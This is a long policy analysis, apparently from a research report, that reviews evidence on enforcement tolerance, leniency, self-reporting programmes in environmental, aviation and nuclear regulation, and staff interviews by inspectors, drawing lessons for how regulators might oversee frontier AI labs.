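Some drivers had been using the tolerance, but most had not. A driver who aims for the edge of the tolerance would slow down by as much as it shrinks, in this case 16 km/h, but average speed fell by less than a sixth of that. About three-quarters of drivers had been within the limit even when they could exceed it by nearly 20 km/h without a penalty. Some of them may not have known how large the tolerance was, whereas an AI lab would probably know exactly how long its grace period was.

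ETSC reports that the number of offences processed did not increase after the authorities lowered the threshold, even though the cameras now acted on much smaller excesses. This should somewhat reassure a regulator that hesitates to shorten a grace period because it fears having too many cases to handle, as long as it tells firms about the change beforehand.

The researchers changed the threshold and publicised it at the same time, so they can't say how much of the effect came from each. The trial also covered only one stretch of rural road, and it measured speeds, so any safety benefit is inferred from the slower traffic.

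### Staying below an AI threshold

A driver who exceeds the speed limit by less than a camera's tolerance is still breaking the law, but a lab that keeps its model just under a threshold in an AI rule may have done nothing wrong. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because lawmakers want to spare the developers of smaller models the burden. Labs' own safety frameworks add capability thresholds, and if a lab stops short of a dangerous ability because of one, the rule has worked.

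It is a problem if a lab's reported number stays below the threshold while the actual risk rises above it. For example, a lab might leave some of a model's training compute out of its total, or test the model with so little effort that it scores below its real ability. In either case, the report would look the same as one from a lab that had actually held back.

Counting models near a threshold is unlikely to show whether tolerated violations stay just under the line or grow, because there are so few large models. Suppose there are 40 models and a smooth curve predicts that two of them will fall just below the threshold. Chance would still put four or more there about 14% of the time. Models may also cluster there because labs choose similar training budgets for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the size of the available data centres.

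The studies of plants and drivers can't show whether AI developers deliberately stay just below thresholds. A planning document in which a lab shrinks a training run because of a threshold would be more direct evidence, though the decision might still be lawful. To check whether a low score is genuine, outside evaluators would have to repeat the test, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Do lenient tickets lead to more offences?

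Florida's tickets also provide some of the best evidence on whether people who receive leniency go on to break more rules. Goncalves and Mello compared drivers stopped by strict officers with drivers stopped by lenient ones in the same county and on similar shifts. Directly comparing drivers who got a discount with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The data covered about 1.7 million tickets that 1,960 officers wrote between 2007 and 2016. Whether a driver met a strict or lenient officer was close to random, since an officer's strictness was unrelated to the driver traits that predict reoffending.

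Raising a driver's fine by $125 reduced the chance of a ticket for another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. A 10% higher fine cut later speeding offences by about 1.3% and crashes by about 0.4%. The crash result is less precise, but it doesn't depend on whether the police chose to write another ticket. Drivers given higher and lower fines faced the same penalties for any future offence, so the difference must come from the experience of paying a larger fine.

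If the aim was to prevent offences, officers also gave discounts to the wrong drivers. They tended to impose the full fine on drivers with a higher risk of reoffending, who responded least to it, and to give discounts to drivers who would have responded more strongly than average. A regulator that forgives firms with good records might make the same mistake. But leniency had only a small effect on reoffending here. Goncalves and Mello estimate that ending all discounts would have reduced it by 2.2%.

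This is evidence that leniency leads to slightly more violations, but not that it leads to worse ones. The researchers mainly counted whether drivers offended again, and did not test whether someone who got a discount at 15 miles per hour over the limit later drove at 30 over. Every driver in the study also got a ticket and a fine, so the results don't show what a complete pardon would do.

### Experiments on escalating dishonesty

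Psychologists have tested more directly whether small wrongs lead to large ones, though with students and small sums of money. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) is a much-cited paper about the people who are supposed to catch violations. In its first experiment, 76 people looked at pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid them more, but they risked a $5 penalty if a random check found that they had approved a bad one.

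For half of the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, people in the gradual group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the other group. In a second experiment with 74 people, the researchers paid participants for the accuracy of their own guesses. Those who had seen the gradual increase still guessed higher, at $11.14 on average against $10.23, so their sense of the right answer seemed to have drifted.

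Bazerman no longer believes this finding. In a 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, he wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the original result. The failed replication is reason enough to give the finding little weight. Separate allegations of data fraud against Gino, which she has denied, concern papers published between 2012 and 2020, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*, so they do not include the 2009 paper. If the finding were reliable, regulators would have reason to worry that an official who had accepted a lab's report three days late, then five, then eight, might hardly notice when the next one was two weeks late.

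*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) studied the people who commit the violations. In one of its four experiments, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers see who had taken too much. Some students could earn $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Others earned nothing until the third round, and a third group could earn $2.50 throughout. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, students whose rewards rose gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others.

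The researchers attribute the difference to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that what they are doing isn't wrong. It is easy to excuse taking an extra 25 cents, and someone who has already found an excuse can use it again when the amount is larger. In another of their experiments, the researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat. A prompt warning letter might affect a manager similarly, so a regulator may have reason to acknowledge a minor violation even when it doesn't intend to punish it.

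Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite in four experiments on bribery. In the first, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for contracts. Some players could bribe an official with a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others could first offer a banquet, which gave a smaller advantage, and then add the holiday. Both options cost the same in total.

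Players were more likely to pay for the holiday when the game offered it straight away. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports that in the first experiment, the odds of serious bribery were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt version. If 20% of players in the gradual version had paid for the holiday, that ratio would mean about 55% in the abrupt one. The pattern held in the later experiments, including one in which players won real money. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that players nonetheless consistently rated serious bribery as less moral than the mild kind.

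One possible reason is that a single bad act is easier to excuse than several. *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers co-wrote for Scientific American, suggests that people can tell themselves it was a one-off. The game's design may also explain part of the disagreement with Welsh and colleagues. Students in the maths experiment could cheat in the last round whether or not they had cheated before, whereas players in the gradual version of the bribery game had to bribe the official twice to get what other players got from one bribe. If people dislike each act of wrongdoing, having to commit two will put some of them off, even if the small bribe makes the large one easier for those who carry on.

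Neither experiment included anyone who noticed the small violation and let it go. The students who took an extra 25 cents thought that nobody knew. A lab that has received a warning knows that someone noticed, which could keep its violations from growing or, if the warnings never have consequences, make them grow faster. Each experiment also lasted a few rounds, while a lab's habits form over years and involve many people, some of whom may object.

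Still, the bribery results should make regulators wary of being reassured by a clean record, because serious breaches don't always grow out of small ones. A lab that has filed every report on time might still release a model that failed a safety test if a competitor were about to launch and the market seemed to be at stake. Officials watching for late reports would get no early warning of this, and strict penalties for late paperwork would do little to prevent it.

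## Programmes that forgive violations firms report themselves

If a firm's small breaches don't reliably predict its large ones, the regulator needs another way to learn about the large ones. The firm often knows about them already, and several US agencies have offered leniency to those who report their own violations. The programmes in pollution control, aviation and nuclear power have run for decades and produced plenty of reports, but it is much less clear how many of those reports contained information the agency badly needed.

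### The terms of the EPA Audit Policy

In the 1990s the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, audited its own operations and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that the state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on Coors' own disclosure, although officials would never have known about the problem otherwise. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to audit themselves.

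EPA responded in 1995 with the Audit Policy, which cuts the penalty when a firm finds, discloses and corrects its own violation. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists nine conditions for the full discount. The firm must find the violation through an audit or a similar systematic programme, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must tell EPA within 21 days, before any inspection or lawsuit begins, and correct the violation within 60 days. It must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. A firm that meets every condition except the systematic audit gets a 75% discount.

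The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm or imminent danger, and those that breach an existing order or settlement. It also excludes repeat violations, meaning those similar to one at the same site within the past three years or at the parent company's other sites within the past five.

Even the full discount covers only the punitive part of the penalty, so the firm still owes whatever it gained by breaking the rule. Pfaff and colleagues explain why using a factory that expects an inspection every December. If reporting a violation cancelled the whole penalty, the factory could switch off its smokestack scrubber each January, pretend to discover the fault in November, and keep ten months of savings.

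### Mostly paperwork

EPA defended the policy by pointing to how many firms used it. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and colleagues examined what those firms were disclosing by coding the case files from 1994 to 1999 and comparing them with the violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Self-reported | Ordinary enforcement |
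|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 (agency cases), $527,236 (court cases) |

More than half of the self-reported violations were failures to notify local authorities about hazardous substances, a breach that hardly ever appeared in EPA's own cases. Unauthorised discharges into water made up 11% of the cases EPA handled internally and 0.03% of the self-reported ones. A single company could also inflate the totals. Of the 600 violations described in a 1998 EPA newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell officials about batteries containing sulphuric acid. EPA had apparently counted each battery separately.

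A missing report can still be serious, because a fire crew entering a building needs to know that there is acid inside. For two kinds of chemical-inventory violation, self-reported cases drew higher average fines than those EPA found itself. But for most of the violations that firms commonly reported, self-reported cases drew lower fines, even when Pfaff and colleagues compared breaches of the same section of the same law.

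The design of the discount may explain much of this. A firm that confesses pays only the non-punitive share of the penalty, while a firm that keeps quiet pays all of it if EPA finds the violation. Confessing is therefore cheaper on average when the non-punitive share is smaller than the chance of detection, however large the total penalty is. GTE had gained only $52,264 from its violations and faced a punitive fine of $2.38 million, so its non-punitive share was about 2%, and confessing made sense if the chance of detection was higher than that. If a factory had saved enough on pollution equipment to raise that share to 40%, confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of detection was above 40%.

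Under the same terms, an AI lab that filed a report late would lose little by admitting it, because it would have gained little from the delay. A lab that skipped a month of testing to beat a competitor to market may have made a lot of money, and would have almost no reason to confess if the regulator insisted on recovering the gain. But letting the lab keep it would encourage other labs to skip testing too.

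EPA gives no discount for violations that firms find through legally required monitoring, which rules out more of the serious cases. The pulp mills that Shimshack and Ward studied had to measure their discharges every month, so any excess they found that way could not qualify. Pfaff and colleagues doubt that mandatory monitoring explains the whole pattern, since firms did report a few emissions violations. But the rule would matter a great deal for AI, because a lab's most important findings are likely to come from safety tests that the law requires. Anyone copying EPA's terms into a safe harbour for labs would have to decide whether to drop this rule.

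Pfaff and colleagues also raise the possibility that firms report some violations to distract officials from worse ones, though they had no direct evidence of this. They argue more firmly that many trivial reports could take staff away from major violations, because EPA chooses its own targets in ordinary enforcement but has to deal with whatever firms report.

### Whether self-reporters improved

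The Audit Policy could be worthwhile even if firms confess only trivial violations, because a firm has to audit itself to earn the full discount and may fix other problems in the process. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this with plants regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 plants that had reported their own violations with about 19,300 that had not. Matched plants were in the same industry and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They then counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, which regular audits ought to prevent.

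After a plant reported a violation, its abnormal releases fell by 20% compared with those at matched plants, or about 0.35 fewer a year when the average plant had been having 1.7. Releases fell by 23% at plants with clean recent records. The 7% fall at plants with recent violations could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a real difference between the two falls is weaker, with a p-value of 0.06.

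The plants supplied the release figures themselves, which could bias the result in either direction. A plant that has begun auditing will probably notice more leaks, which would mean the true improvement was larger than 20%. Managers who want to keep a plant's new reputation for honesty might leave some leaks out. Matching also can't account for a change that the earlier records don't show, such as a new manager who reported the old violations and also replaced the tanks.

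Toffel and Short (2011) concluded in the published version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that firms that reported their own violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This doesn't conflict with the results of Pfaff and colleagues, because a firm that reports only a missing form may still become safer if the same audit also found a corroded valve.

The EPA had declined to promise fewer inspections to firms that reported their own violations, but they got fewer anyway. In Toffel and Short's 2008 paper, inspections fell by 17% after a plant reported a violation, though the drop was detectable only among plants with clean records. Stafford also found that hazardous waste sites were less likely to be inspected after reporting their own violations, but in that study sites with poor records benefited more.

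The two results have opposite implications for the red-herring theory. If Toffel and Short are right, inspectors eased off at plants that were improving, but if Stafford is right, the firms most likely to have something to hide could reduce their inspections the most by reporting a minor violation. The studies cover different laws, and both could be correct if inspectors were already leaving compliant waste sites alone. Neither study found a firm using a small confession to hide a large violation. In either case, Kaplow and Shavell's advice to keep inspecting firms that report minor violations almost as often as those that report nothing would be an inexpensive precaution.

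Agency staff also have to read the serious disclosures. Disclosures to EPA have averaged more than 540 a year since 2016, according to a law firm's briefing, Thompson Hine's *Where Have All My Disclosed Violations Gone* (2022), and most now pass through an automated system. EPA spot-checks the simplest reports, which concern the law on notifying communities about chemicals. Violations of any other law go into a second category, where the system automatically sends an acknowledgement and EPA decides on the penalty only if it later considers enforcement. Staff are supposed to screen this category for crimes and imminent hazards, but the agency's inspector general found the controls on this screening inadequate in EPA OIG's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022). A firm could therefore have admitted to something dangerous without anyone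 at EPA acting on it.

The policy was still in force in August 2025, with the same nine conditions, according to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025).

### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation's oldest scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, protects individuals more than companies. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the contents. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation some other way, a person who reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must not have had another in the previous five years. The scheme excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows the person isn't qualified for the job.

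These terms solve a problem that EPA's leave open, which is that a firm may stay quiet to keep what it gained from a violation. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake usually gains nothing, so the regulator has no profit to recover and the pilot has little reason to stay quiet. The reports can also reveal a hazard that no single airline would recognise, such as two runways that crews keep confusing.

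But confidentiality makes the scheme hard to evaluate, because outsiders can't match a report to the pilot's later record. In 2004, when the scheme was almost thirty years old, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" for it (quoted in Toffel and Short).

### The FAA's turn from penalties to correction

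In 2015 the FAA extended leniency well beyond people who report themselves. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, inspectors respond to most violations with counselling, training or a change in procedures, if the violator is willing and able to comply. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), inspectors must refer a case for legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk to safety, or if the violator failed to complete an earlier correction. They can choose whether to refer repeated violations.

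Enforcement actions by the seven FAA offices that took any in 2012 fell from about 9,100 that year to about 2,700 in 2019. Most of the drop was in administrative actions, such as warning letters, which went from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Legal actions, such as fines and suspensions, declined only slightly. The median fine stayed at around $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90. So the FAA mainly replaced one mild response with another, and its record after 2015 doesn't show what happens when a regulator stops punishing violations.

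The best evidence for the programme comes from an airline that reported many cases in which its mechanics had installed the wrong parts. A team traced one cause to an overcomplicated parts catalogue, which a fine would probably not have revealed, and helped the airline fix it. The airline later reported fewer wrong parts and shared the solution with others in the industry. FAA officials told GAO that airlines had become more willing to report such mistakes.

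Other cases went badly. FAA inspectors found that an airline's maintenance provider was not carrying out required inspections and responded with compliance actions. The provider kept missing the inspections for 20 months, but the agency did not move to enforcement, despite its own guidance to do so. The FAA also let Southwest Airlines fly for nearly two years while many of its aircraft did not comply with weight and balance rules. In both cases the transport department's inspector general, rather than the airline, made the FAA's handling public.

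When GAO asked whether the change had made flying safer, the FAA couldn't say. No office was in charge of the programme, and nobody had evaluated it across the agency. Of the eight offices that enforce safety standards, three had begun their own evaluations, two planned to, and three had no plans. Officials in one of the three with no plans said they already understood the benefits. Most of the people GAO interviewed, in the FAA and in industry, thought the programme was working, but they supported this with anecdotes. FAA officials also pointed to falling numbers of fatal accidents, but accepted that the programme was not the only cause. GAO (2004) had already reported that the FAA lacked ways to measure how well its enforcement worked.

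The FAA has since carried out GAO's three recommendations, and GAO has closed them. The FAA set up an executive council to oversee the programme, started collecting data centrally, and by May 2025 had completed four years of annual assessments. Among other goals, it assesses whether violators correct the violations it has discovered. This would have exposed the maintenance provider's 20 months of inaction, but it can't show whether airlines are disclosing more of the violations that the FAA hasn't discovered. The assessments are also internal, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether safety has improved.

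### Low-level violations at nuclear plants

Each nuclear plant runs a corrective action programme, in which staff log problems, rank them by importance and track the repairs. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Enforcement Policy, a violation at the lowest of four severity levels normally becomes a "non-cited violation" if the plant has logged it in this programme and restores compliance within a reasonable time. Inspectors describe the violation in their report, but the plant pays no fine and doesn't have to send a formal written reply. A wilful violation normally doesn't qualify, and a plant can lose this leniency if a violation recurs because the earlier repair was inadequate.

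This leniency rewards the plant for correcting a violation, whoever found it, whereas EPA's discount requires the plant to find the violation first. The plant therefore has little reason to argue with an inspector over a small finding, but also less reason to look for violations the inspector has missed.

The arrangement relies on employees logging what they see and managers ranking it correctly. The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) said the commission expected plants to review concerns promptly and give them the right priority. It also acknowledged that employees may think their supervisors are less receptive when a concern would be expensive to resolve or would delay the schedule.

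### What Davis-Besse's staff had already seen

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in coolant leaking through the crack had eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

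The damage had developed over years. Staff saw boric acid on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns but never removed all of it. By 2000 the deposits were rust-coloured, a sign that steel was corroding. Rust and boric acid were also clogging the filters of the air monitors inside the containment building, so staff had to change them far more often than usual.

The plant's staff thought the deposits came from leaking joints above the lid, a familiar problem, and treated them as routine. The commission considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and its inspectors knew about some of the symptoms but didn't connect them. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, commission staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for an inspection by the end of December. The company objected, and the commission let the reactor run until mid-February. The commission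 later found that the company had given it incomplete and inaccurate information about the lid, and in 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million.

Forgiveness alone does not explain this, because nobody had recognised the hole and so the commission had not knowingly excused it. Heavier penalties for small faults might have made managers clean the lid properly, which would have revealed the damage, but they might also have discouraged staff from logging the deposits at all.

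Davis-Besse is better evidence about the conditions attached to leniency. The commission's terms require a plant to correct its faults, but the boric acid kept coming back. A regulator that took repeated faults seriously would have asked why, however minor each entry looked. The FAA made the same mistake with the maintenance provider when it kept accepting promises of correction for 20 months. An AI regulator could make it too if a lab logged the same dangerous-capability test as incomplete before three releases in a row, each time promising to finish it for the next one.

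### Serious problems or trivial ones?

On the available evidence, firms mostly reported trivial violations under the Audit Policy, though Toffel and Short mention some that admitted sending hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install required pollution controls. The most persuasive example is the wrongly installed parts in aviation, but there is no published count of how many such problems leniency has revealed there. At Davis-Besse, the plant's own system recorded the symptoms but missed the most serious problem.

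Leniency seems to have worked best where the person reporting had gained little from the violation and someone then investigated the cause, as with a pilot's mistake or a confusing parts catalogue. It helped less where admitting the problem would have been expensive. Davis-Besse's managers would have had to keep a reactor shut while workers cleaned and inspected the lid, and waiving the fine for the deposits would have offset very little of that cost. An AI lab that suspects its new model is dangerous is in a similar position, because delaying the release will usually cost it far more than any fine.

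A sharp rise in the number of reports doesn't prove that a programme reveals serious problems. The FAA's airport office recorded more compliance actions after 2017 mainly because it had told inspectors to concentrate on particular areas, where they found more violations. EPA's totals could jump because one telephone company reported violations involving its batteries. Even a rise in serious reports wouldn't prove that firms had become more candid, since their conduct might have worsened.

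The missing figure is the number of serious problems that nobody reported. A regulator could estimate it by thoroughly inspecting a random sample of firms, including firms that had reported nothing. Suppose the inspectors find 20 serious problems, of which firms had already disclosed two. If a similar sample a few years after the leniency begins also contains 20, of which firms had disclosed eight, the programme is probably working, however much or little total reports have grown. If firms had still disclosed only two, the extra reports were about something other than serious problems.

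None of the three agencies appears to have judged its programme this way. EPA would have had to inspect many facilities to find enough serious violations, whereas an AI regulator would oversee few enough labs to inspect every one.

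## What regulators learn by interviewing staff

A regulator that inspected every AI lab would still miss a lot if its inspectors only read documents. A skipped test leaves no result to find, and a release file can mark an evaluation as completed whether staff spent three weeks on it or an afternoon. The people who did the work know how long it took. They also know about things that nobody has a reason to write down, such as a shortcut everyone uses to avoid a slow approval step, or a manager's hint that a bad result would be unwelcome just before a launch.

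Nuclear regulators have relied on workers' knowledge for decades. According to GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997), it is "physically impossible" for NRC inspections to detect every hazard, so the commission needs workers to report some of them. At Davis-Besse, an inspector who asked staff which part of their job had become harder would probably have heard about the clogged air filters, but someone would still have had to realize that the clogging was related to the reactor lid.

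### Who is in the room

The NRC regulation *Notices, Instructions and Reports to Workers* (1973) lets inspectors talk to workers privately as much as the inspectors think a thorough inspection requires. A company representative may accompany them during the rest of the visit but has no right to join these talks. Workers may also approach an inspector privately about any past or present condition that they believe led to a violation.

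A worker can also request an inspection in a signed letter that gives specific grounds. The plant receives a copy by the time the inspection starts, but the worker can ask the commission to remove their name and any others in the letter. The commission must agree unless there is good cause to refuse. If the grounds are reasonable, it must inspect as soon as practicable, and its inspectors may look beyond the original complaint.

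These provisions don't require workers to answer an inspector's questions. To compel an interview, the commission issues a subpoena. It then normally keeps witnesses apart, and each may bring a lawyer of their choice. That lawyer may also represent the company, which may make the employee reluctant to say anything the company would dislike. The commission can exclude a shared lawyer only if it has "concrete evidence" that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the investigation. It must explain its reasons in writing within five working days, and the witness can appeal, which suspends the subpoena. Employees can avoid the problem by hiring their own lawyers, but that costs money and may make their managers wonder why.

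American workplace-safety inspectors have similar powers under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. They can question employees privately, and their agency can subpoena testimony. A worker who files a complaint can ask the agency to keep their name from the employer. The Act forbids retaliation, but a worker who suffers it has only 30 days to complain, compared with 180 for nuclear workers.

Bank supervisors spend more of their time questioning managers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the main US supervisor of national banks keeps staff permanently on site at those with assets above $500 billion. Its examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and federal law prohibits banks from punishing employees who give regulators information about possible violations. What examiners learn is generally kept from the public, but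 that does little for a junior employee who is worried about their manager. Permanent presence helps that employee in a different way, because if examiners talk to staff every week, a conversation with an examiner attracts little attention.

### When protection arrives too late

The NRC and the US Department of Labor share the job of protecting nuclear workers from retaliation. NRC (1996) explains that the commission acts against the company but doesn't obtain a personal remedy for the worker. The Labor Department can order the company to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, damages and legal costs. The commission treats retaliation by senior people more severely. As GAO describes the policy, retaliation by senior corporate managers falls in the most serious of four categories, and retaliation by a first-line supervisor falls in the third.

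This protection is strong as written, but long delays have weakened it in practice. The law gave the Labor Department 30 days to investigate a complaint and 90 days to issue a final order, but regulations allowed extensions. In 1993 the department's inspector general called the office that prepared final decisions a "burial ground" for cases. Its 26 oldest cases had been waiting there for an average of seven and a half years. Another count of the backlog included 129 complaints from workers who had raised health and safety concerns. Those had waited an average of two and a half years, time that even a worker who won would have spent without the job.

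The department had cleared this backlog by 1997, but GAO found that it still had to make decisions faster overall. GAO also found that the two agencies had not finished acting on recommendations to reduce the financial burden on workers while they waited.

Retaliation also affects people other than its target. In its policy statement, the NRC warns of a "chilling effect", in which workers who believe a colleague suffered for raising a concern keep their own concerns to themselves. Shimshack and Ward found that a fine on one paper mill improved conduct at its neighbours. The effect of a dismissal could similarly spread through a workplace, but reduce safety. For an AI regulator, one badly handled case could make staff at several labs less candid in interviews, since researchers often know people at competing companies.

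### Three different promises

An interviewer who tells an employee "you won't get into trouble" could mean that the regulator will be lenient with the employee, that it will be lenient with the company, or that the company will never learn who spoke. Each promise rules out a different consequence of speaking, so an employee who mistakes one for another may take a risk they didn't intend.

Suppose a lab skipped a required evaluation on a manager's instruction, and an engineer knew about it. The table gives illustrative figures for what the engineer and the manager could each expect to lose by telling an inspector.

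| Expected loss from speaking | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator penalises the person | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Shares and bonus lose value because the regulator penalises the lab | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Lab retaliates after learning who spoke | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $180,000 |

Suppose also that each of them cares enough about safety to speak if the expected loss is below $30,000. Confidentiality is enough for the engineer, because it reduces the loss to $15,000. Leniency for both the engineer and the lab would still leave a loss of $60,000, so the engineer would stay silent. The manager would stay silent under confidentiality, which leaves a loss of $160,000, but would speak if leniency for both the manager and the lab reduced it to $20,000.

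If this is roughly right, a regulator needs to keep lab employees' names secret to hear from most of them, but it doesn't need to forgive their labs. Forgiveness matters more for people whose own wealth depends on the lab. At AI companies, that may include many engineers as well as managers, because staff are often paid partly in shares.

Schemes that forgive self-reported violations differ in what they offer and to whom. EPA's Audit Policy offers leniency to the company, while the NASA scheme for pilots offers both confidentiality and leniency to the person who reports.

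Promising leniency to individuals lets a company put forward a junior employee to take the blame for a decision made higher up. Promising to forgive the company for whatever its staff reveal would weaken deterrence, for the same reason that Kaplow and Shavell's model doesn't support complete forgiveness of self-reports. An inspector may also have no authority to make either promise if other officials decide on penalties.

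Regulators may not be able to keep an employee's identity confidential. If only three people knew about a skipped test, managers can guess who mentioned it as soon as an inspector asks for the results. A court may also order disclosure. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An honest interviewer therefore promises not to volunteer the employee's name, and explains that others may still work it out.

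Employees who talk privately to an inspector may still have to tell their employer about the problem. The NRC requires plants to instruct workers exposed to radiation to report promptly any condition that may lead to a violation, and the right to a private conversation doesn't cancel that instruction. Its 1996 policy also says that employees who approach the commission should normally have told their employer already, or do so at the same time. Some commenters on a draft objected that this would discourage workers from coming forward, and the commission removed one of the stronger sentences. Telling the employer makes sense because the plant can usually fix a fault faster than an inspector can, but it takes away most of the benefit of talking in private.

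### Coached answers

A company can influence an interview without threatening anyone, by choosing which employees the inspector meets, having a lawyer rehearse them, or sending a manager to "help with technical questions". Some preparation is legitimate, since an engineer may need to look up dates, but companies have a legal motive to go further. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that evidence that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly may help prove negligence in a later lawsuit.

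Inspectors can make coaching less useful by picking interviewees from work logs instead of accepting the company's list, and by speaking to several people separately on the same day. If four engineers describe a delay in identical phrases, inspectors have reason to ask each of them for details nobody would think to rehearse, such as what they worked on while they waited. Former employees are worth interviewing too, because they have less to fear from the company, although some may hold shares in it or have signed confidentiality agreements.

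Charnock and colleagues warn that a predictable schedule of visits gives a lab time to tidy its documents and influence how staff behave. Unannounced visits reduce this risk but are hard to arrange at a lab where visitors need vetting and supervised access to sensitive systems.

### How candid are staff?

The official reviews of the American nuclear industry in the 1990s are discouraging. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general reported in July 1993 that workers who had raised concerns believed the commission did little to protect them from retaliation or to investigate it promptly. Six months later, a commission review team concluded that the protection was insufficient. These reviews drew heavily on people who had complained of retaliation, so they can't show how the average worker felt.

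The commission didn't know either. According to another report by its inspector general in December 1993, it had no programme for assessing the atmosphere at plants unless serious problems had already occurred. In 1997 GAO reported that the system still lacked knowledge of whether workers felt free to speak. This matters because an inspector who hears no complaints can't tell whether a plant is well run or its workers are afraid to speak. One aim of the NRC's inspections of how plants find and correct problems is now to confirm that a plant has a "safety conscious work environment" (NRC 2026).

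*NRC Safety Culture* (2017), from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, blames severe safety problems at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone plant in Connecticut on workplaces where staff felt unable to raise concerns. Both are well-known failures, so they don't show how often plants with a similar atmosphere avoid serious trouble. The explanation for Davis-Besse is also incomplete, because staff there had misunderstood where the boric acid was coming from and couldn't report a danger they hadn't recognised.

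Homewood and colleagues review research on why people hold back from auditors and other outside reviewers. Some fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, and others think speaking up will change nothing. Money also matters. In one study they cite, people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. A successful model release could be such a reward for a lab's staff. But the review also cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, so interviews can produce information that the company's own reporting system has missed.

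Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow people to say. These remedies are sensible and come from other kinds of auditing, but the researchers did not test them at AI labs.

None of this evidence shows whether leniency makes people more candid. The nuclear reviews concerned retaliation, not how heavily the regulator punishes the company for what its workers reveal. An agency could test this by interviewing staff at many similar sites about violations it had already confirmed from records. Interviewers would promise confidentiality at every site, and a reduced penalty for the company at a randomly chosen half of them. The agency could then compare how many of the known violations staff mentioned in each group. There are too few frontier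 labs for such a test, so the evidence would have to come from another industry.

### Interviews at AI labs

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) suggests that a US agency regularly interview AI lab employees, mainly to detect national-security threats early. The interviews would cover the lab's most impressive and most worrying model abilities, how far AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose semi-structured staff interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on unexpected answers. They also favour regular in-person meetings, because a determined violator might physically or digitally block employees from contacting an authority.

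Regular interviews also make whistleblowers harder to identify. If an inspector speaks to all twelve members of a team every quarter, managers can't tell from the appointment list who raised a problem. They can much more easily identify a single employee who asks for a meeting.

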